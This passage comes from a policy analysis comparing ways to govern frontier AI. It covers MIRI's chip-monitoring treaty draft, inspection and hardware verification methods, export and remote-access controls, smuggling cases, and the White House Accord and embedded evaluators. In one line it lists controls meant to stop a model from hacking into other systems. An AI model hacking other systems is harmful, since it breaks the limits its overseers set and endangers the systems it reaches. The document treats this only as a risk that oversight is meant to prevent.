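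MIRI does not think a purely voluntary scheme would work, because some owners would refuse and because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. It also thinks governments could not ignore existing chips even if new ones soon outnumbered them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. For example, 10,000 unmonitored H100s could reach the prohibited level in little more than a day, however many monitored chips there were elsewhere.

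Article V of the treaty gives each Party 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but the timetable in the appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. A government that found a 50-chip cluster in month 18 would meet the appendix's timetable but breach Article V. The drafters could fix this by making 120 days the deadline for owners to report and giving governments longer to find owners who did not.

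Monitoring chips will also become a bigger task if governments wait. *The Closing Window: How Governments Could Lose Their Ability to Restrain Advanced AI* (2026) warns that selling chips to many small buyers would make it much harder to consolidate them later. It suggests limiting such sales and steering small users towards cloud services, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres. A government could do this now, without a treaty, although the policy would favour big cloud providers over their smaller competitors.

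### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors must count the chips, but it is harder to tell whether a chip is running an existing model, which is legal, or training a new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), describes a method that resembles a financial audit. The owner declares what its chips have been doing. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work to check the declaration, then add up the remaining chip time to see whether it would have been enough for a forbidden training run.

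The share of computing capacity that inspectors must account for depends on the size of the cluster and the length of the period. On MIRI's assumptions, 1,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a month, so inspectors who can account for 61% of that capacity can rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations within the month. If a developer might spread the run over a year, inspectors would need to account for about 97%. With 100,000 chips, they would need to account for more than 99% even for one month. They would also need a jointly trusted facility in which to rerun the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

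Off-chip monitoring avoids some of these problems by measuring a cluster from outside. Chips must exchange far more data during training than when answering users' questions. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but give them only a slow connection to everything else. This connection would carry text to and from users but not the numerical updates that a large training run needs. Inspectors would not need to see any code, which matters because AI companies' trade secrets are hard to protect during an inspection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related method that records fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a cluster. The fingerprints would give inspectors evidence of how the owner used the chips, but inspectors would still have to work out whether that use was legal.

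Bandwidth limits may become less effective because developers are learning to train with less communication. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but inspectors might eventually need lower bandwidth limits or a different test.

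On-chip monitoring would build the checks into the hardware or its software. A chip could count its own operations, or stop working if a regulator did not renew its licence. Location checks are the closest to being ready. Servers in known places send a coded message to the chip and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between each server and the chip. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, which someone with physical access might extract and use elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising a chip by tiny quirks of its hardware instead. The prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

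Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table shows the ones that matter most for the MIRI draft.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Let people count chips and check equipment | Usable now |
| Power measurement | Reveal heavy computing, but not what kind | Usable now |
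| Software location checks | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Operation counters on the chip | Measure the size of a training run | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Let inspectors replay parts of a run to confirm the owner's account | Needs research and development |
| Hardware off-switches | Stop a chip whose licence has lapsed | Needs research and development |
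| Joint cryptographic approval | Prevent a large run from starting until several governments agree | Speculative |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty are mostly the least mature. Developing them might take 18 months to four years, and spreading them widely enough another four years. By then the chip industry, whose concentration makes the mechanisms enforceable, may have started to disperse. Ansari expects that to happen between about 2032 and 2036. The ratings come from one researcher's reading of published work, so companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. MIRI is more hopeful, and thinks technicians could retrofit existing chips within one or two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

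A few mechanisms, including power measurement and on-site inspection, are exceptions to Ansari's pattern because they are both usable now and valuable for a treaty. MIRI's plan depends on inspection, which people would carry out until the technology matures. If they could not do it well enough, the chips would be shut down. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this regime technically sufficient for chips that inspectors know about, because cutting the power always works. But they set aside legal, commercial and political obstacles, and most of the opposition to shutting down data centres would arise there.

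Some private businesses already have permanent government inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are present. These officials work for the owner's government, whereas the MIRI draft would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres and vice versa. For military and other sensitive sites, Article VII of the draft allows more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. This is stricter than the American nuclear agreement, which lets the United States keep inspectors out of such places. MIRI admits that other countries might still consider this arrangement unfair.

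### Pooling chips under an international body

Some proposals go further and would place most frontier chips under an international organisation, which would develop the most advanced AI. The organisation would begin with today's largest training centres and gradually merge them into a few secure sites. Member states could use its models for approved purposes and would regain control of more chips as the situation became safer. In one version, perhaps 30% of members could also vote to switch off the organisation's chips remotely, so that neither the organisation nor a few powerful states could protect a dangerous project.

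This version is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which from 1952 put the coal and steel industries of six countries, some of them recent enemies, under a common authority. The authority could give companies orders and fine them directly, without waiting for national legislation, which makes the Community a good precedent for binding companies. It is a weaker precedent for pooling, because mines and steelworks kept their existing owners.

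Pooling would simplify inspection. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors must distinguish legal from illegal work at many sites that belong to competing firms. If only one organisation may train advanced models, any large training run elsewhere is a violation, and companies no longer have rivals to race against. But a government would first have to take control of its companies' most valuable equipment, and probably pay for it. The organisation would also be very powerful, and the off-switch is only a partial check on it, since a 30% minority could use the switch to extract concessions on something else. MIRI mentions an internationally monitored development project as one possible condition for eventually lifting its restrictions. Monitoring first and pooling later seems more realistic, because governments can ask owners to accept inspectors without first agreeing on who should run the world's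 AI.

### Misuse, the national lead and the cost to industry

Opponents of chip monitoring often describe it as a step towards a surveillance state. MIRI concedes that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training runs and records of AI researchers. In reply, it argues mainly that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built and controlled a superintelligence might leave between one and ten people with unrivalled power. This argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, and it doesn't make the monitoring safer. MIRI also suggests limiting the authorities' powers, sharing control between countries and publishing what the authorities do.

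*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, gives a more practical answer. It defends a rival scheme called Plan A, under which the United States and China would register and inspect chips and could eventually halt them remotely, while letting AI keep improving at a controlled pace. The post compares these rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must also register and admit inspectors. By its rough estimate, the rules would move the chip industry from average to about the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden.

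The comparison works for the chip rules, which apply to businesses and institutions and leave ordinary people's devices alone, but not for MIRI's restrictions on research, under which officials would interview scientists to check what they were working on. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but those people would lose a good deal of freedom. The draft can't easily drop the research restrictions, because without them research progress would soon make the 16-chip threshold too high.

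Countries that buy chips have a different worry about abuse. The draft envisages mechanisms that would let its Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, disable chips if it could not verify compliance. Ansari expects importing states to resist any system that gives a few chip-producing countries such power over them. MIRI would allow the council to grow, but this doesn't resolve the objection because existing members would decide whom to admit.

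MIRI acknowledges that the United States would lose its technological lead, but argues that the lead is small. In 2025 it estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart had noted that Washington could regulate frontier AI for a while without a treaty if export controls and good security preserved the American lead. Six months does not leave much time for that, so the lead is a poor substitute for an agreement. But whether to give it up still depends on whether the risk of extinction is as high as 10%, and on whether MIRI is right that even a 10% risk is unacceptable.

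Policy advice in Washington is far more modest than this. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), recommends that the two countries exchange technical best practices, avoid anything resembling an arms control deal and leave export controls out of negotiations. MIRI imagines governments adopting its draft in stages, starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information, then notifying each other of large training runs, and only later negotiating limits.

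MIRI's reply to concerns about the cost to industry is that companies would keep their chips and could go on running existing models. This is reasonable for a cloud provider that rents out chips for that purpose, but it helps little if a developer's business depends on releasing better models. By 2025, about 30 models had already exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the proposed limit. Cloud providers could also be hurt by the requirement to switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify. MIRI expects good on-chip mechanisms to take two to five years to develop and notes that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a chip switched off at the beginning might be nearly worthless before anyone could safely turn it on again. Paid storage and buy-back are mainly for small clusters, so the owner of a large data centre would have to rely on whatever compensation its own country's law provides.

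## Making access to chips and markets depend on joining

A government that puts every chip under monitoring has to find the owners, overrule the ones who object and perhaps compensate them. Conditional access instead leaves companies free to refuse oversight, but gives them a reason to accept it because they can't get chips, cloud computing or customers without it.

The best argument for making access to chips and markets depend on joining is that it works on companies outside the members' legal authority. A developer in a country outside the agreement can ignore foreign inspectors, but it still has to buy chips and find customers, usually abroad, and the governments that control those chips and markets can set conditions on access. An agreement could also start with only a few countries because, as Belfield points out, the companies that dominate the supply of advanced chips are in the United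 States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips are also hard to stockpile, since each generation goes out of date within a few years or even months. A company that accepted oversight to get one generation and then broke its word would have trouble getting the next.

Conditional access may also change what companies ask of their own governments. A developer that already pays for inspections will want its competitors to pay for them too, and one that has lost its foreign customers will want its government to join the agreement.

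### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how access to markets could depend on joining. Countries would pass licensing laws covering models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Data centre operators could not serve unlicensed developers. The proposed International AI Organisation would then examine each country's laws and its regulator's ability to enforce them, and certify the countries that passed. Certified countries would refuse to import AI products whose supply chains ran through uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and models to uncertified countries.

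Suppose a developer trains a model in an uncertified country. A bank in a certified country could not use the model, and a foreign car maker could not sell cars there if the cars' software relied on it. Although the developer has broken no law at home and faces no fine, it loses those customers until its government passes and enforces a licensing law, so it has a reason to ask for one.

Aviation already works roughly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and it can bar the airlines of countries that fail. Because it assesses countries rather than individual airlines, a careful airline can lose its American routes if its regulator is weak.

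Members lose trade when they punish outsiders, so each would prefer that the others do it. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with outsiders would lose its own certificate. Members would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, instead of having to act together to enforce them. They acknowledge that this stronger version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few key markets left.

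Import bans are likely to work better against large vendors than against software that anybody can copy. An official can turn back an aircraft, but people in certified countries can download a published model without buying anything. Trager and colleagues expect that governments would need new ways of controlling software. Governments would find it even harder to discover that a foreign supplier had used an uncertified model to design an ordinary product. The scheme also leaves out AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, which creates the same loophole as a national security exclusion from inspections.

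### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement applies the same pressure to the supply of chips. It borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless international safeguards cover it. Members of the chip agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state unless Belfield's proposed International AI Agency had found that state compliant.

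The agreement would begin with a register that gives each advanced chip a unique identity. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it. Suppliers would then keep a chain of custody, so the last recorded holder would be responsible if a chip disappeared, and auditors would check the records at random. In a third phase, manufacturers would build in security features such as location checks or limits on connecting chips into large clusters. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the fourth phase. Governments could also apply the rule to individual firms by barring a developer from accumulating enough chips for a frontier training run unless it had accepted domestic regulation.

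Belfield expects members to enforce this out of self-interest, because a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, would undercut their own firms. But Belfield acknowledges drawbacks. The plan would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries. Importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent a system that lets only some countries have the technology, and China might see it as another hostile act. Belfield replies that existing controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while this agreement would at least offer a way to get them. That is a good reply if the offer is genuine, which depends on how the United States uses its controls.

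### How American controls reach foreign companies

Export controls normally apply to goods that leave a country, but the American foreign direct product rules also cover some goods that were never in the United States. Coverage depends on the American technology or software used to make the item or the plant that produced it, the item itself, and its destination or user (Federal Register, 2022). A Taiwanese factory that uses American technology to make an AI chip may therefore need permission from Washington to ship it to a third country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the version of the rules for advanced computing still applies to destinations worldwide.

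Export controls also apply to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which need the same licence as their parents wherever they operate, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). The US government can attach conditions to a licence. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of a licensed chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. It requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment and the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A licence could likewise require the buyer to declare large training runs.

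These controls left a gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could still rent time on them in Southeast Asia (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows the gap.

Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre in any country if they know that it provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online retailers, are exempt. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United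 States. That exemption requires regular reports, but law firms disagree about whether the exporter or the recipient must file them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a separate licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies.

The threshold for a large amount of computing is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,840 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Under the assumptions behind MIRI's 16-chip limit, 750 H100s would take about 16 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level that MIRI would prohibit, and more than four years to reach 10²⁶. The rule makes it hard to rent enough chips in one place for a frontier run but still permits training that MIRI considers too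 dangerous.

The bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. This is fairly close to Trager and colleagues' idea of holding a country responsible for its companies. In the week before the bureau released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia may have had other reasons, but an international inspectorate would need the same information.

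### Cloud providers and chip tracking

A cloud provider knows who pays for its chips and how many they use, and it can disconnect a customer without sending anybody abroad. The November rule uses this by requiring chip sellers to find out how data centres check their customers. If a data centre won't give enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use. The checks must cover customers' owners and customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf, and they continue after the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator may need a licence for chips it installed earlier if it starts renting them to a restricted customer.

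*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares such duties to banks' obligation to verify their customers. As with banks, a customer might evade the checks by hiding behind a company with respectable owners, or by splitting its order and renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. Providers have little incentive to look hard, because they lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away.

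The rule controls transfers of chips because export law has traditionally covered goods, not rentals. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access itself. An international agreement could use the same customer checks, but providers would ask whether a customer had declared its training run and accepted the required tests, instead of where its parent company was based.

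Congress is also close to requiring chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The defence bill isn't law yet, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

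The House committee's March 2026 version gave the department a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among methods, including periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move chips before a predictable inspection. This seems right, and short-notice inspections would be an easy improvement.

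In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its processors for government audits. The feasibility objection is therefore weaker than it was in the spring. CSIS raises a better objection, that a chip in the same place in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Tracking would help build a register of chips, but it would not show inspectors what anyone was training.

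### What trade bans did for older treaties

The most successful example of conditional access is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and aerosols. Members could not import CFCs from non-members from 1990, or export CFCs to them from 1993. Members later also banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-members. A country could avoid these restrictions without joining if it showed that it was following the protocol's rules.

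South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The trade bans probably helped, but they were not the only inducement. In 1990 the Parties set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs of complying, and China and India joined within two years. An AI agreement that copied the bans but not the fund would lack this second inducement.

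The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, had resisted regulation for years. It began supporting international limits in 1986, before the protocol's trade bans existed. The United States had already banned CFCs in most aerosols, and a lawsuit by environmentalists threatened to bring further rules that would bind American producers but not their European competitors. International limits would apply to both. DuPont could also expect to sell substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and needed regulation to create a market. CFCs made up only about 2% of the company's sales. In 1988, after new evidence of ozone loss, it promised to stop making them.

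A cap on training restricts AI developers' main product, and unlike DuPont, they have no substitute to sell in its place. Testing and inspection rules are a closer parallel to DuPont's case, because a developer could keep selling its models and would mainly want its rivals to follow the same rules.

Since April 2000, the Chemical Weapons Convention has also barred its members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that have not joined. Companies that expected to pass inspections had more to lose from being shut out of trade than from being inspected. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American industry group, helped negotiators work out the inspection rules and supported ratification, warning that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty.

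But four states remain outside the convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have security reasons for staying out, and a ban on a small part of the chemical trade was unlikely to outweigh them. Governments that treat AI as a military asset may make the same calculation. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the sanctions on North Korea's nuclear programme as a precedent for dealing with states that refuse to join an AI agreement, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite those sanctions.

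Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others as evidence that treaties with trade-linked enforcement are the most likely to work. The review's main finding was narrower than that. It found that treaties about trade and finance consistently achieved their aims while most others did not, and that enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to improve the others. This gives some support to trade penalties but does not show that adding them to a security treaty would make it work as well as a trade agreement.

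### Smuggling, front companies and China's own chips

Belfield judged in 2024 that chip smuggling was relatively small, but later figures look worse. CSIS cites analysts' estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips, which the company had deliberately weakened to satisfy export rules, had reached China through grey markets since October 2022. One per cent of them would be enough for a cluster of 10,000 chips. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, which manufactures chips that other firms design.

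*US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (Anews, 2026) reports that an American indictment describes smugglers using hairdryers to move serial-number labels from genuine Nvidia-equipped servers to dummies. Officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, of diverting technology to China, which the company denies. An inspector who counted labels would have missed the hairdryer scheme, and a paper register would have listed the servers as present.

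The November rule makes Huawei's method harder to repeat. It requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips need a licence unless a recognised designer ordered them, and it narrows the ways to rebut this presumption. Other smuggling will continue as long as Chinese companies want chips they can't buy legally. An agreement that let them buy the same chips in return for inspection would remove some of the demand for smuggled chips, although a developer planning a forbidden run would still pay smugglers.

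China can also make its own chips. The MIRI team thinks China is copying each step of production slowly, and Belfield estimated that self-sufficiency was years or decades away. But CSIS argues that export controls have given Beijing a justification for investing heavily in domestic firms such as Biren and Moore Threads. As these firms' chips improve, access to Nvidia's chips becomes less valuable to China.

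The American offer has already lost some of its appeal. Nvidia has stopped selling China the licensed H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell, and tells investors to expect no revenue from the country. Less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion from the region in the three months to October. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that another of its chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown features, which Nvidia denied. Such features would make a chip useful for enforcing an agreement, but Chinese officials are unlikely to accept them if only Americans control them.

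China can also apply pressure. In September 2025 the United States extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, which many industries need. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* (2025) reports that both governments then agreed to suspend the measures, so the American rule lasted about six weeks. China's commerce ministry has also threatened countermeasures over the November 2026 rule, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

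### Whether a rival could join

Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, is the closest thing to a club of chip-supplying countries. In mid-November 2026 the United States signed a Pax Silica declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, protect infrastructure and resist economic coercion. VOA's list of signatories does not include Taiwan, home to TSMC, or the Netherlands, home to ASML.

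Signing the declaration has not given members easier access to chips. The day after the State Department announced it, the Commerce Department released the rule that imposes new licence requirements on Singapore and the Emirates. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli chip designers also can't qualify for the rule's "authorized" status. If signing a declaration doesn't earn better treatment, other governments have little reason to expect that accepting inspectors would.

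Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed forming closed, exclusive groupings in AI. This objection would be easier to answer if China could meet the conditions for membership, but current American policy depends mostly on where a company comes from.

| Scheme | What decides access | Could a Chinese developer qualify by accepting oversight? |
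|---|---|---|
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Whether its home country meets common standards | Yes, if China obtained certification |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Whether its home state complies with the AI agency's safeguards | Yes, if China complied |
| November 2026 rule | Where the customer or its parent has its headquarters, and how much computing it uses | Only if the Commerce Department grants a licence |
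| AI Overwatch Act, pending in the defence bill | The chip's capability and destination | No, for Blackwell-class chips, for at least 18 months |

The current conditions on access to chips are written to keep chips from China, so they can't persuade China to accept oversight. China couldn't meet those conditions however much inspection it allowed. An agreement could use the registers, customer checks and tracking software, but access would have to depend on conduct rather than nationality, and the same test would have to apply to American companies. Exempting firms with headquarters in the United States makes sense for stopping diversion, but it would look absurd in a treaty meant to restrain the leading developers. China would also want a say in who passes the test, since it is unlikely to let Washington decide whether Chinese firms qualify.

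If the United States and China did agree, conditional access would put much more pressure on other countries. The MIRI team argues that a coalition of the two countries and close US allies would make it virtually impossible for an outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI chips. A small state that wanted to become a compute haven would have no other supplier, and its developers could lose access to the two largest markets. Conditional access therefore seems better suited to bringing in the remaining countries than China.

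The United States might still use chips as an incentive in negotiations with Beijing. Under the November rule, officials review licences case by case, so they could in principle favour a Chinese developer that admitted inspectors. But President Trump has suggested that China might buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, which would make access depend on the chips' age rather than on anything China does. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law, negotiators will be unable to offer Blackwell chips for at least the first 18 months.

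## Binding firms by their own commitments, and the case against compulsion

Domestic legislation, chip monitoring and conditional access all depend on governments putting pressure on companies. The fourth view is that governments should let companies take the lead, writing their own safety rules, hiring outsiders to check them and agreeing on common standards with their rivals.

The most obvious argument for this view is speed. The United States took 32 months after ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention to issue rules for chemical plants, while a company can change its rules in weeks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this argument in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wrote that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should set standards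 together in the meantime.

Companies also have the expertise and the training records, and they usually learn first that a model has misbehaved. They can replace a test as soon as it stops being useful, whereas a legislature might have to amend a statute. A company's own rule also covers its training runs in every country where it rents chips, which would avoid the three-government problem.

Voluntary commitments also give the state no new power. Amodei called for legislation in a second essay on 30 November. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, replied that the essay dealt at length with keeping AI under control but ignored how to control the regulators who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with heavy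 regulation. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most start-ups, but not one that wanted to compete with Anthropic.

Amodei thinks good practice can spread without laws, through what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but points out that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which pushes its rivals to race too.

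Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough. The September essay called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it also covers unwilling companies. Most of those who argue that companies should police themselves are in the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that "it is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility" (The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*).

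### The White House Accord

The main product of this view is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (which some reports call SpaceXAI) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company that trains or deploys frontier models is supposed to set up four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

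- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes them if they do not.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

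The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and agreed that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

The White House said on 3 December that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet these dates, they will have gone from signature to working auditors in about three months, faster than any treaty regime in this field could.

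But the Accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a date or dismisses its auditor in February. It is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and Trump called it "morally binding". A committee of the company's own board would judge any breach. A regulator or an investor might sue a company that falsely claimed to be complying, but a company that openly withdrew would have made no false claim.

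The promises are also vague. The signatories have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), so six auditors could approve six different sets of controls. The Accord also does not limit the size of a training run or the capabilities of a model. A company could train an extremely dangerous model and still comply fully, provided it monitored the model and its controls worked as intended.

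The Accord also does little to bind chip owners. Executives from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, but none of them signed. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, rent chips to other developers. No Chinese company signed either. As a substitute for an international agreement, the Accord therefore covers most of the leading American developers but few of the other businesses that own chips.

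It could still be useful as a first draft of a law. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that Congress is considering a bill with many of the same elements, the FRONTIER Act, and that California and Illinois have passed laws on AI audits. Trump has also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, due to report around the start of February. Its charter reportedly covers whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches and hacking incidents to the government (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

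### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the Accord by letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Amodei had proposed this in September, arguing that outsiders with access like an employee's can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes. Embedded assessors can watch the training process and talk to the people running it, while an ordinary auditor might see only a finished model and a policy document.

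In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic gave this kind of access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

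OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff, plus others with less access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire |
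| Access | Similar to an employee's, for the METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Company's power over reports | Narrow redactions but no veto, for the METR staff | Redaction of confidential information, requests for delay |

These terms are better than international inspectors would probably get. The 1998 American law on chemical inspections normally keeps inspectors away from research data, whereas METR's staff can see some of the most sensitive research at Anthropic. A company can admit assessors like these because it chose them and trusts them not to help a competitor. An inspectorate that included officials from a rival country would struggle to earn the same trust, so one practical design would have embedded assessors do the detailed inspection and report their conclusions to a national authority.

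The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' independence. A bank can't ask a government examiner to leave, but Anthropic and OpenAI grant evaluators access by agreement and could decline to renew it. Some evaluators also depend on the companies for money. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years.

### A proposal for limits

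The assessors check whether a company keeps its promises but do not decide how powerful a model it may build. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

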